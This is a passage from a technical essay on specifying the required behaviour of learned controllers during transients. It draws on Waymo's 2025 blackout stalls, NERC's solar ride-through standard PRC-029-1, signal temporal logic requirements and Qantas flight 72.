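A trip that always stops an insulin pump is not enough, because the right action depends on the transient. If the patient's blood glucose is falling dangerously, the pump should stop. But if the controller is delivering too little insulin and glucose is rising, stopping the pump makes things worse, and a patient with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin can become seriously ill within hours.

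Trips can do harm even in a plant that has a safe state, because a sudden shutdown is itself a transient. Rapid cooling stresses thick metal walls, for instance. Suppose one in every 100 successful shutdowns cracks the vessel. Each demand then leads to damage with a probability of

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.011.

A shutdown system that never failed would only reduce this to 0.010. The damage from successful shutdowns also grows in proportion to the demand rate, unlike the damage from hidden failures. At ten demands a year, the vessel would crack about once a decade. Engineers could make the shutdown gentler, but if it has to be fast, the only other remedy is a controller that needs it less often.

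The usual alternative to shutting down is to hand over to a backup controller, as the F-16's automatic recovery system does when a pilot loses consciousness. But the backup has to take over in the middle of a transient, so engineers still need a performance requirement, though for a controller simple enough to verify. Operators who chose a learned controller because no simpler one could control the plant don't have this option.

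### Many copies stopping at once

Copies of a learned controller share their training, so a disturbance outside that training is new to all of them. If 1,000 machines each stop for an hour a year at unrelated times, usually none are stopped at any given moment. But if the same event stops them all, whatever normally takes over from a stopped machine may not be able to replace 1,000 at once. Grid operators have seen this happen with solar plants, large numbers of which have disconnected during a single fault.

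Another example comes from San Francisco, where a fire at a PG&E substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and wait for the answer. The wait works much like a trip, since a stationary car is normally safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

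Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point. They had no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers began to slow. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

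A backlog of this kind can build up suddenly. In an invented example, 20 remote workers who each need 30 seconds per request can together answer 40 requests a minute. They can keep up with 35 a minute, but if 50 a minute arrive, the backlog grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars.

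Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of them, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion or erratic human drivers. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, over four for every long stop. By that measure most cars coped, so a test of one car at one dark intersection might well have found nothing wrong.

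These percentages understate the effects on the city. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold. So the event overloaded the hotline as well as the remote workers. Some robotaxis also blocked others, and Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

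The official and company accounts mostly agree. SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so the figure is probably Waymo's count of stops. SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals matches Waymo's "over 96%".

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the scale of the disruption was concerning, but that it appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. On this view, Waymo needed more remote workers or should have suspended the service earlier. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, similarly called for backup remote operations. A confirmation rule that Waymo had chosen caused the stops, so they are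 not evidence that a neural network drives badly past dark signals.

But Waymo changed how its cars respond to a blackout as well as how its staff manage one. It now marks a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. It also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which lets staff act sooner.

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that its rulemaking needed to address. Koopman argued in the Cyprus Mail article that regulators should now require some proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. After Waymo cars stalled again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked in a letter to the state, quoted by EVwire, that operators demonstrate their readiness for major events through tests and exercises before they deploy. Such a requirement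 would have to cover the whole fleet. It might limit how many cars can be waiting for help at once during a citywide blackout, and for how long.

### Harm inside the limits

A plant can be damaged without ever reaching its trip threshold. Suppose the vessel's learned controller overcorrects for a fouled pipe, so that the temperature swings from 280 to 320 °C and back every two minutes. The trip at 327 °C never acts. But the contents, which should stay at 300 °C, may spoil, the valve wears out, and the walls expand and contract 720 times a day. Engineers often estimate such fatigue with Miner's rule, under which each swing uses up 1/N of the metal's life if the metal would fail after N swings of that size. If the walls can withstand 20,000 swings of 40 °C, they will last about 28 days.

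Slow recovery raises the demand rate even if the controller's peak deviations are acceptable. The pump fault described earlier takes the vessel from 300 °C to a peak of 322 °C. If the controller then takes an hour to bring the temperature back down, a second fault during that hour will probably cause a trip. If it takes 80 seconds, the vessel can withstand the second fault as it did the first.

In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) describe a network that steered a simulated car safely but poorly along a straight path at constant speed. Using an automated solver, they proved that a car starting within 1 unit of the path, and pointing roughly along it, would never stray more than 5 units away. In a simulated run, the car stayed within 5 units but had a large distance error. Training with a wider safety margin reduced the error,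 but it still settled at more than 0.5 units. The car followed the path closely only after the researchers added terms to the training objective that favoured settling on the path. Adjusting those terms to make the car settle sooner tended to increase its overshoot.

The example shows that even a mathematical proof that a controller stays within its limits does not establish how well the controller behaves inside them. This was a toy problem, and retraining fixed the behaviour, so we cannot tell from it how common such behaviour is.

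Engineers could add more trips, such as a timer that shuts the vessel down after ten minutes above 315 °C or a counter that does so after 50 large swings. To choose those settings, however, they have to decide how much oscillation and how slow a recovery they will accept, which is much of the work of writing a performance requirement. Shutting down also cools the walls quickly, which uses up some of the life that the counter was meant to save. A better defense of relying on trips is that slow harm leaves people time to act. An operator who sees the temperature swinging has days to switch to a PID loop. But that works only if someone is watching and the harm is slow. A patient whose blood glucose swings widely for an afternoon may have less time.

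### When the thermometer is wrong

A trip acts on a reading, which may be wrong, and feedback can hide the error. Suppose the vessel's thermometer drifts, so that its reading falls a further 0.1 °C below the true temperature each minute. The controller keeps the reading at 300 °C by cooling a little less each minute, so the true temperature rises by 0.1 °C a minute. After 500 minutes the vessel is at 350 °C, but a trip that uses the same thermometer doesn't act because the reading is still 300 °C.

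A PID loop would make the same mistake, so this weakness is not specific to learned controllers. A performance requirement on how the controller responds to its readings would not help either, because it already responds to them correctly. The remedy is to give the trip its own thermometer, so that it would shut the vessel down after about 270 minutes.

Engineers often install three identical sensors, such as thermometers, and trip the plant when any two read too high. If each sensor has a 1% chance of being broken when the plant needs it, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least two are broken is about 0.03%. But if 5% of failures affect all three sensors together, perhaps because the same technician calibrated them wrongly, the chance that the trip fails rises to about 0.08%, mostly because of these shared failures. A fourth identical thermometer would not reduce that risk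 much, so it is better to add a different kind of measurement, such as the pressure in the vessel or a comparison of the heat going in with the heat that the cooling water carries away.

### The case for relying on trips

The best argument for relying on trips is that engineers can work out how likely a trip is to fail. The vessel's trip consists of a sensor, a comparison with a fixed number and a switch. Engineers can list the ways each part can fail, collect failure rates from other plants that use the same parts, and test the whole chain by feeding in a false reading of 330 °C. They can't yet do this for a neural network, because no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, according to *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation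 and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Testing alone does not solve the problem. To show with 95% confidence that a network fails in fewer than one in 1,000 transients, engineers need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure. The trials must also contain the same mix of transients that the plant will meet, and nobody knows that mix for unforeseen transients. Engineers must repeat the trials whenever they retrain the network. A performance requirement based on such tests may make engineers overconfident in the controller and tempt them to skimp on the trip.

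A trip also greatly reduces the evidence needed about the controller. Suppose the vessel's owner accepts damage once in 10,000 years. Without a trip, the owner would need about 30,000 plant-years of operation without damage to show with 95% confidence that the controller meets that limit. With an independent trip that fails once in 1,000 demands, the owner only has to show that demands come at most once in ten years. That takes about 30 plant-years without a demand, which a fleet of 30 vessels could collect in one year if they all met the same mix of conditions.

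This argument strongly supports having a trip and never replacing one with a performance requirement. It is weaker support for relying on a trip alone, because the calculation still requires a limit on the demand rate, and that limit depends on how the controller responds to disturbances.

### A better trip or a specified response

A faulty sensor requires only a better trip, one with its own instruments and preferably a different kind of measurement. The demand-rate argument depends on whether engineers can afford a trip reliable enough for high-demand operation. If they can, the controller's behaviour no longer determines whether the plant meets its damage target, although it still determines how often the plant shuts down. If they cannot, they have to keep demands on the trip rare, for example by requiring that the temperature stay below 325 °C when the cooling flow drops by a fifth.

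When many machines trip at once, more capacity to deal with stopped machines helps, but it is not enough if a single event can stop more of them than anyone can reasonably prepare for. The machines then have to be able to keep operating through the event. The case for a performance requirement is clearest when trips are hazardous or harm occurs inside the limits, because moving the threshold solves neither problem. A lower threshold would stop the vessel's oscillation sooner, but it would also shut the plant down in transients that the controller could have handled. If each shutdown risks cracking the walls, the extra shutdowns make the vessel less safe.

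## What did the electricity grid learn from relying on trip settings?

Three times between 2016 and 2022, a short circuit lasting about a twentieth of a second led solar plants in California or Texas to cut their output by more than 1,000 megawatts (MW). A mandatory standard already governed the plants' trip settings. US regulators have since replaced it, for these plants, with a standard that specifies how a plant must respond. These events are the closest thing to a real test of whether trip thresholds are enough, but the plants ran conventional software, so any lessons apply to learned controllers only by analogy.

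### How an inverter keeps in step with the grid

Solar panels produce direct current (DC), while the North American grid uses alternating current (AC), whose voltage completes 60 cycles a second. An inverter converts DC to AC by rapidly switching its output on and off. Its current has to be in step with the grid's voltage, so the inverter must track the voltage's phase, which is how far the voltage is through its cycle, measured from 0 to 360 degrees.

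Most inverters estimate the phase with a phase-locked loop, a small feedback loop of its own:

1. The loop compares its estimate of the phase with the measured voltage.
2. If the voltage is ahead of the estimate, the loop raises its estimate of the grid's frequency. If the voltage is behind, it lowers that estimate.
3. The loop moves its phase estimate forward at the new frequency and starts again.

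On a quiet grid, the estimated frequency stays very close to the true frequency. But a short circuit, which engineers call a fault, can shift the voltage's phase almost instantly. Suppose the phase slips back by 18 degrees within one cycle. In the 16.7 milliseconds of a normal cycle, the voltage advances by 342 degrees instead of 360, so a program measuring frequency over that cycle computes 60 × 342/360 = 57 Hz, even though every generator on the grid may still be turning at almost exactly 60 Hz. Measured over six cycles, the same slip would give 59.5 Hz.

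### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire reached a group of high-voltage lines in southern California and caused 15 faults in a day. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated. Its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) found that protective equipment cleared every fault normally, but four of the faults made solar plants stop generating. The worst lasted 42 milliseconds and stopped 1,178 MW of solar generation, although it had not disconnected any of the plants from the grid.

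About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that measured a frequency below 57 Hz and tripped within 10 milliseconds, although the grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. When manufacturers played recordings of the fault into their inverters, one model's phase-locked loop again measured a frequency close to 57 Hz.

The trip setting came from a misreading of NERC's standard PRC-024, which covered generators' protection settings. Its frequency table for the western grid had the words "instantaneous trip" beside 57 Hz, which meant that a plant was allowed to trip at that frequency, but manufacturers thought it had to. The manufacturer and California's grid operator agreed on a five-second delay before tripping on low frequency, which is much longer than a false reading caused by a fault lasts.

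Another 450 MW or so went into momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current. Many inverters did this whenever the voltage fell below 90% of normal. They were supposed to resume quickly once it recovered, but these took about two minutes to return to full output. A further 100 MW or so tripped on excess direct current, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found. (These figures are rounded and add up to slightly more than the total.)

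Once operators knew what to look for, they found that these losses kept happening, and NERC lists eleven between August 2016 and May 2017. Its simulations suggested that a single fault could push the voltage below 90% for inverters supplying about 7,200 MW. Those inverters would have to restore their output within five seconds to keep frequency from falling so far that the grid automatically disconnected customers.

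### Odessa, twice

On 9 May 2021 a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa, Texas. Protective equipment cleared the resulting fault in three cycles, or 50 milliseconds. *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), a report by NERC and the regional reliability body Texas RE, puts the total loss of generation at 1,340 MW. The gas plant lost only 192 MW. Solar plants up to 200 miles away lost 1,112 MW, about a quarter of what solar was producing in Texas at the time.

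A similar fault occurred near Odessa on 4 June 2022, and the loss was almost twice as large. NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance* (2023) reports a loss of 2,555 MW, of which 1,711 MW was solar. The Texas grid used 2,343 MW of its 2,442 MW of available fast reserves, leaving 99 MW.

The causes of the solar losses are below. The figures for 2021 come from NERC and Texas RE, and those for 2022 from an early breakdown by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2022).

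| Cause of lost solar output | 2021 (MW) | 2022 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of synchronism | 389 | – |
| Phase-jump protection | – | 385 |
| AC overcurrent | – | 445 |
| AC overvoltage | 416 | 295 |
| Unbalanced DC voltage in the inverter | – | 198 |
| Momentary cessation | 153 | 131 |
| Slow recovery after low voltage | – | 147 |
| Frequency trips | 69 | 50 |
| Unknown or not analysed | 85 | 59 |
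| Total | 1,112 | 1,710 |

Loss-of-synchronism protection caused 35% of the lost solar output in 2021. One manufacturer's inverters shut down when the phase of the voltage shifted by about 10 degrees, then waited five minutes before restarting. The manufacturer decided that its other protections made this one redundant. ERCOT confirmed that owners had disabled it throughout Texas, and no inverter tripped on it in 2022.

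But the same manufacturer's inverters also had phase-jump protection, which tripped them if the angle between voltage and current changed by more than 15 degrees within half a second. It is meant to detect islanding, when a small part of the network is cut off from the rest and an inverter should stop powering it. A distant fault can cause the same shift in angle. In 2022 this function caused the loss of 385 MW, almost exactly the amount lost to the disabled function the year before.

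The largest loss in 2022, 26% of the total, occurred when the inverters' control software drove their current above its rated value during the fault. Overcurrent protection, set at 1.4 to 1.5 times the rated current, shut them down within a fraction of a millisecond. In this case the trip was arguably the right response to the controller's error. Of these failures, this one is closest to what people fear from a learned controller, which might also handle a disturbance so badly that it trips the plant.

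Owners were slow to apply even well-known remedies. In 2022, six years after the Blue Cut fire and despite NERC's repeated warnings, some plants still had equipment set to trip at 57.5 Hz with no delay. A software update for the unbalanced DC voltage had been available since similar events in California in 2021, but the affected plants had not installed it.

### How a plant could comply and still drop out

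PRC-024 defined a "no-trip zone", a range of voltages and frequencies with a time limit for each, and required owners to choose protection settings that would not trip the plant within that zone. NERC and Texas RE found plants tripping while the voltage at their connection to the grid was well within the zone.

Where and how voltage was measured explains part of this. The standard's voltage limits applied to a time-averaged value at the point where the plant meets the grid. Many inverters instead tripped on the instantaneous voltage at their own terminals, which can differ greatly from the voltage at the grid connection during a fault. In 2022, some were set to trip if the terminal voltage exceeded 1.25 times normal for 0.2 milliseconds, which is about an eightieth of a cycle and too short to change the average much.

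Other trips fell outside the standard because they were triggered by phase or by the direct current inside the inverter. Some manufacturers and owners also argued that an inverter in momentary cessation had not tripped, because it remains connected.

Auditors would not have caught these problems, because they checked an owner's documents and not what the plant did in a fault. One plant lost 147 MW in 2021 to overvoltage trips set exactly on the edge of the no-trip zone, and its operator could not say what equipment the trips protected. Several owners told the investigators that their plants had "operated as designed". NERC and Texas RE concluded that the grid needed a ride-through standard, which would require plants to stay connected and keep operating through a disturbance.

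The two Odessa faults show a weakness in correcting trip settings one at a time. Removing one trip exposed the next, and nobody could tell from a list of settings whether the whole plant would stay connected. Most of the plants might still have stayed connected with longer delays, better averaging and no redundant protections. The events cannot rule this out, because owners had not applied most of the recommended changes.

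Simulation did not reveal the problem in advance either. Grid planners' usual models leave out events lasting less than a cycle and much of an inverter's internal protection. NERC also criticised ERCOT's checks on the models that owners submit, because the checks favoured models that met the grid's requirements, whether or not they matched the plant.

### What the new standard demands

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves NERC's standards. In Order 901 (October 2023), FERC directed NERC to write performance requirements for inverter-based plants, which include solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines. Industry voters did not approve a draft until the fourth ballot. FERC accepted the resulting standard, PRC-029-1, in July 2025 with Order 909, *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025).

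PRC-029-1, NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources*, sets out a "must ride-through zone". For solar and battery plants, the voltage part of the zone is as follows.

| Voltage, relative to normal | How long the plant must ride through |
|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | No requirement |
| 1.10 to 1.20 | 1 second |
| 1.05 to 1.10 | 30 minutes |
| 0.90 to 1.05 | Indefinitely |
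| 0.70 to 0.90 | 6 seconds |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 3 seconds |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 1.2 seconds |
| Below 0.25 | 0.32 seconds |

In the 2021 Odessa fault, the voltage fell to 0.72 per unit at the gas plant's connection to the grid and to 0.54 at the worst-affected point that NERC and Texas RE report. Under the new standard, solar plants would have to stay on for six seconds at the first voltage and three seconds at the second, much longer than the 0.05 seconds the fault lasted.

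The plant must also ride through frequencies from 58.8 to 61.2 Hz indefinitely, and frequencies outside that range but between 57.0 and 61.8 Hz for just under five minutes. These requirements apply as long as the frequency changes by no more than 5 Hz per second. To prevent another Blue Cut, the standard forbids owners to base frequency settings on a single instantaneous measurement. It also forbids instantaneous voltage trips that use less than one full cycle of data.

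Besides staying connected, the plant must keep exchanging current with the grid while the voltage is low, to support the voltage. It may stop only if the voltage falls below a tenth of normal and the plant would otherwise trip. It must then restart within five cycles of the voltage rising far enough. Once the voltage is back in the range for continuous operation, the plant has one second to restore its output to the earlier level, or to whatever the sun or wind then allows. Grid planners can set a different recovery time. The inverters that took two minutes to recover in 2016 would fail the one-second requirement.

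A fault can also recur, for instance when equipment reconnects a line that is still damaged. The plant must therefore ride through up to four voltage deviations in any ten seconds. The time limits in the table apply to the total time over those ten seconds. If the voltage drops to 0.6 twice, for 1.6 seconds each time, the total is 3.2 seconds and the plant may trip.

PRC-029-1 states the size, speed, duration and repetition of the disturbances it covers, which together make up a disturbance envelope. Outside the envelope, the owner may still use trips to protect the equipment.

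### Exceptions and proof

The standard lets a plant trip on a phase jump only if the jump exceeds 25 degrees and was caused by a switching event on the network, not a fault. A trip at 10 or 15 degrees, like those in Texas, would break the rule even without a fault. An owner who relies on the exception needs a recording of the jump and confirmation of the switching event from the grid's operators or planners.

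Existing plants can obtain exemptions if their hardware cannot comply. The owner has to identify the component responsible and show that no software update or change of settings would make it comply. The exemption covers only the requirements that the component cannot meet, and it ends when the owner replaces the component.

Owners can use simulations and design studies to prove compliance, but they must also keep recordings of how the plant behaved in real disturbances. For penalties, failing to ride through an actual disturbance counts as a "severe" violation, while a design that falls short counts as one of "lower" severity.

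Recordings are strong evidence about past disturbances, but they are available only afterward, and a new plant has none. Waiting for a real disturbance to expose a bad response would be unacceptable for a reactor or an aircraft. The grid can tolerate this better because it keeps reserves, although they nearly ran out in June 2022.

### Why older kinds of generator kept trip settings

Coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants mostly use synchronous generators, whose heavy rotors turn in step with the grid. FERC approved an updated standard for these generators, PRC-024-4, which still governs protection settings. Some commenters thought it unfair to hold inverters to a different standard. According to FERC, NERC replied that the two technologies have trouble riding through disturbances for different reasons.

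Much of a synchronous generator's initial response to a fault comes from the mass of its rotor. Suppose the spinning parts store as much energy as the generator produces in four seconds at full power, and a fault prevents it from delivering any power for 0.05 seconds. The turbine keeps driving the rotor, so the stored energy rises by 0.05/4, or 1.25%. Energy grows with the square of speed, so the speed rises by about 0.6%, from 60 to 60.4 Hz, and the rotor gets about 3 degrees ahead of where it would have been without the fault. An inverter has no such mass, so its response in those 0.05 seconds depends almost entirely on its software and protection.

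By this reasoning, a learned controller is more like an inverter. Its response comes from training, and unless the plant itself changes slowly, nothing about the plant guarantees a moderate response.

The distinction is not perfect, however. Synchronous generators accounted for 844 MW of the loss in June 2022, about a third. One of them was over 450 miles from the fault and shut down because its voltage regulator had been in the wrong mode since 2020. Synchronous generators can also have badly configured controllers, and a standard that covers only protection settings might not reveal the problem.

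### Cost, damaged hardware and unfinished rules

The strongest objections were about equipment that cannot meet the standard. Some wind farms connect to the grid through high-voltage direct-current links, and developers said that riding through the full range could overheat and damage the hardware. Other developers had already ordered equipment for projects that would not be finished in time to qualify for an exemption. The wind developer Ørsted warned that projects would be delayed or cancelled, leaving the grid with less generation, and asked FERC to send the standard back.

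Retrofitting old plants is also expensive. In the 2017 investigation, at least one manufacturer estimated that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. Some manufacturers had gone out of business. Replacing an inverter could mean rewiring the solar panels if new models used a different DC voltage.

Louisiana's utility regulator disagreed, arguing that the exemptions threatened reliability. A strict rule may close plants that the grid needs, but any exempted plant may still disconnect in the next fault. The risk from exemptions depends on how many plants are exempt and whether they are near one another, since a single fault affects a whole region.

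The New York State Reliability Council also pointed out a problem with the wording of the frequency requirement, which has no exception for when the voltage is outside the zone. Read literally, the requirement could require a plant to ride through zero voltage indefinitely. FERC declined to order a correction but encouraged NERC to consider one.

Some commenters preferred that NERC adopt IEEE 2800, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers with more technical detail and more exceptions to protect equipment. NERC used the standard's terms for the zones but not all of its exceptions, and FERC left that choice to NERC.

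As of October 2026, the effect of the exemptions is unknown. FERC gave NERC until late August 2026 to decide whether direct-current links and unfinished projects need special treatment, and to clarify what evidence an exemption requires. FERC has put off judging whether NERC has done enough to offset the exemptions until it receives NERC's last set of standards under Order 901, which covers planning and operational studies and is due on 4 November 2026. FERC also ordered an assessment of how the exemptions affect reliability. That assessment is due 18 months after the year-long window for requesting exemptions closes, which will be 2028 at the earliest.

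### Data centres can drop out too

PRC-029-1 applies only to generator owners, but large consumers of electricity can also disconnect all at once. In July 2024 a damaged 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia caused six faults in under 90 seconds, as automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect it. Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched to their own backup supplies. Losing that much demand pushes up the grid's frequency and voltage, so operators have to cut generation quickly.

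Much of the data centres' equipment counted voltage dips and switched to backup power after three within a minute. This trip made sense for each data centre, since its servers kept running. It caused problems for the grid because so many sites used similar logic and staff had to reconnect them by hand.

ERCOT has since proposed ride-through requirements for large electronic loads. A rule for data centres need not copy the one for solar plants, because a data centre can run on batteries for a few seconds without much harm to the grid if it then returns to grid power promptly. The number of voltage dips it must tolerate and the time it may take to return therefore matter more than whether it draws grid power throughout the fault.

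## How is the required behaviour in a transient written down?

The grid's ride-through standard specifies which disturbances a plant must withstand, what the plant must do during them and when it may disconnect. A requirement for a learned controller needs similar content, which engineers can set out in four parts: the disturbance envelope, the permitted response, the behaviour beyond the envelope, and the conditions under which the controller must not cause a trip.

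### The four parts

For a sudden rise, or step, in the vessel's heat input, the disturbance envelope might cover steps of up to 15% of the normal heat input, however sudden and however long, as long as they come at least five minutes apart. It should also describe the plant's state when the step arrives, for example that the temperature is within 3 °C of 300 °C and that fouling has reduced the cooling pipe's flow by no more than a tenth. Without these conditions, the controller would also have to handle a step that arrives at 318 °C, in the middle of another transient.

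In the permitted response, the temperature must not exceed 320 °C in the 120 seconds after the step. It must also come within 3 °C of 300 °C no later than 60 seconds after the step, and then stay there for 60 seconds.

Larger steps will occur eventually, so engineers have to decide which of these demands to give up first. For steps of 15 to 30%, they might drop the settling deadline but still require the temperature to stay below 324 °C. For even larger steps, they might accept a handover or a trip. *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (Meng and Fan, 2023) builds this kind of ranking into a robot's controller. A program predicts the robot's path under the neural network's commands and checks it against the requirement. If the path fails, the program samples other paths, and if none meets the whole requirement, it chooses one that still meets the safety conditions.

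A controller often cannot measure the disturbance, so it cannot directly detect whether it has left the envelope. Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, use the plant's error instead. In normal operation, a neural network controls the speed of their wheeled robot, which weighs several tonnes. If the error exceeds a set threshold, a less accurate but more robust controller takes over for the rest of the run. If it exceeds a second, higher threshold, the robot shuts down. The user can adjust both thresholds, including how much overshoot to allow.

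The last part of the requirement is that the controller must keep the plant from reaching a trip threshold during any disturbance in the envelope. The vessel trips at a reading of 327 °C, which may happen at a true temperature of 324 °C if the thermometer can read 3 °C too high. The 320 °C limit therefore leaves a margin of 4 °C. The same clause should cover every other device that can take the controller out of service, such as a novelty monitor, but it must not let the controller block or delay a trip. The other parts of the requirement are still needed, because a controller that holds the vessel at 323 °C for an hour also avoids a trip.

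### Writing the response as a formula

Ordinary wording is often ambiguous. "Settles within 60 seconds" could mean that the temperature first enters the band around 300 °C within 60 seconds, or that it stays in the band from then on. Engineers can avoid this ambiguity with signal temporal logic (STL), a formal notation for conditions on measurements over time. Its main operators are "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), each with a time interval in seconds. □[0,120] means that a condition holds at every moment of the next 120 seconds, and ◇[0,60] means that it holds at least once in the next 60.

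With T for the temperature and time counted from the step, the vessel's permitted response is

□[0,120] (T ≤ 320) ∧ ◇[0,60] □[0,60] (|T − 300| ≤ 3),

where ∧ means "and". The second half requires that at some moment in the first 60 seconds, a period of 60 seconds begins during which the temperature never leaves the band.

The formula also gives a robustness value. Each simple condition scores its margin, which is 320 − T for the upper limit and 3 − |T − 300| for the band. "Always" takes the lowest score in its interval, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of its two sides. Here are the scores, in degrees, for four responses:

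| Response to the step | Upper limit | Settling | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks at 316 °C, settles within 2 °C of 300 °C | +4 | +1 | +1 |
| Peaks at 324 °C, settles within 2 °C of 300 °C | −4 | +1 | −4 |
| Peaks at 312 °C, is still at 304 °C after 60 seconds, then settles | +8 | −1 | −1 |
| Swings between 280 and 320 °C every two minutes | 0 | −17 | −17 |

The response that peaks at 324 °C violates the requirement by 4 °C, but it does not set off the 327 °C trip if the thermometer is accurate. An operator who only counted trips would see nothing wrong with this response or any of the others.

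The swinging response shows why the formula needs an "always" inside the "eventually". Every 60-second period contains a peak or a trough 20 °C away from the target, so the settling score is 3 − 20 = −17. If the engineers had written only ◇[0,60] (|T − 300| ≤ 3), the same response would score +3 for settling, because the temperature passes through 300 °C as it swings.

Robustness values have weaknesses. Only the worst margin counts, so a response that peaks at 319 °C and settles exactly at 300 °C scores +1, the same as the response in the first row. The score also depends on the units. Suppose the engineers add a condition that the valve must not move by more than 0.05 of its range per second. This condition can never score above 0.05, so in a good response it sets the overall score, however large the temperature margins are. If they wrote the same limit as 5% per second, the condition could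 score up to 5. Dividing each margin by its own limit or tolerance makes the scores easier to compare.

This formula also stops at 120 seconds, and a vessel that began to oscillate a second later would pass.

### A published example

A small neural network that levitates a magnet has become a standard test case for programs that search for violations of requirements. The network adjusts the current in an electromagnet to move the magnet to a reference height. *BEACON* (Yancosek and Baheri, 2024) requires the magnet to stay below 3.9 mm at all times and to settle at any new reference height within two seconds.

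The settling requirement appears in full in Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*:

□[1,37] ( |Pos − Ref| > 0.005 + 0.03·|Ref| → ◇[0,2] □[0,1] (|Pos − Ref| < 0.005 + 0.03·|Ref|) )

Pos is the magnet's height, Ref is the reference, and the arrow means "if … then". Whenever the magnet is outside the tolerance, it must begin a stay of at least one second inside it within the next two seconds. At a reference of 2 mm, the tolerance is 0.065 mm, or 0.085 mm in a looser version that replaces 0.03 with 0.04. The outer "always" applies the rule at every moment from 1 to 37 seconds, so the magnet cannot settle once and then drift off, as the vessel could after 120 seconds.

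The score of an "if … then" condition is the higher of its "then" part's score and minus its "if" part's score. A run that never meets the "if" part can therefore score well without testing the requirement. If the vessel's requirement began "if the heat input jumps by at least 10%", a run with a jump of 8% would score at least +2 even if the temperature reached 345 °C.

Kötz and colleagues found that the network violates the settling requirement when the reference height changes rapidly and repeatedly. They limited the reference to between 1 and 3 mm but set no limit on how often their program could change it. If a large change came every second, no controller could meet the requirement, because the magnet would never spend a full second inside the tolerance. Such a violation may therefore be due as much to a gap in the disturbance envelope, which needs a minimum time between changes, as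 to a fault in the network. The competition that the test case comes from also has a version that prescribes how the reference may vary.

A third requirement for the same magnet covers its first three seconds with the reference close to 2 mm. It includes the condition ◇[0,1] (Pos > 3.2), so the magnet has to overshoot by more than a millimetre, and a controller that moved it straight to 2 mm would fail. Such a condition is harmless in a test case for search programs, but in a real plant it would be a sign that somebody had based the requirement on what the controller already does.

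### Qantas flight 72

An envelope can specify the size and duration of a disturbance but omit its timing. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. One of its three air data units began to send brief, false spikes in several measurements, including the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight control computers reacted to a false high angle by pushing the nose down. The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and lost 690 feet, and a smaller plunge followed within three minutes. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling.

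The computers ran conventional software, and its designers had thought about spikes. The software compared the angles from all three units. If one of the two it normally averaged strayed too far from the others, the software ignored the new values and used the last good one for 1.2 seconds. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report in 2011, this worked very well except when spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, because a second spike present just as the holding period ended could get through. The Bureau knew of no other case in which this flaw had affected an aircraft's path, in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

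To catch the problem, the requirement had to cover repeated spikes at every spacing. A requirement to tolerate a false reading of any size for up to a second would have missed it, as would a test with pairs of spikes one or two seconds apart. Engineers could at least have found the critical spacing in this software by looking for the timer. A neural network that remembers past measurements may have a similar weakness, with no line of code that shows where it is.

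A limit on the aircraft's true state would not have helped either, because the aircraft was flying normally until the computers' stall-protection functions issued the command.

### Bounding the response to any disturbance

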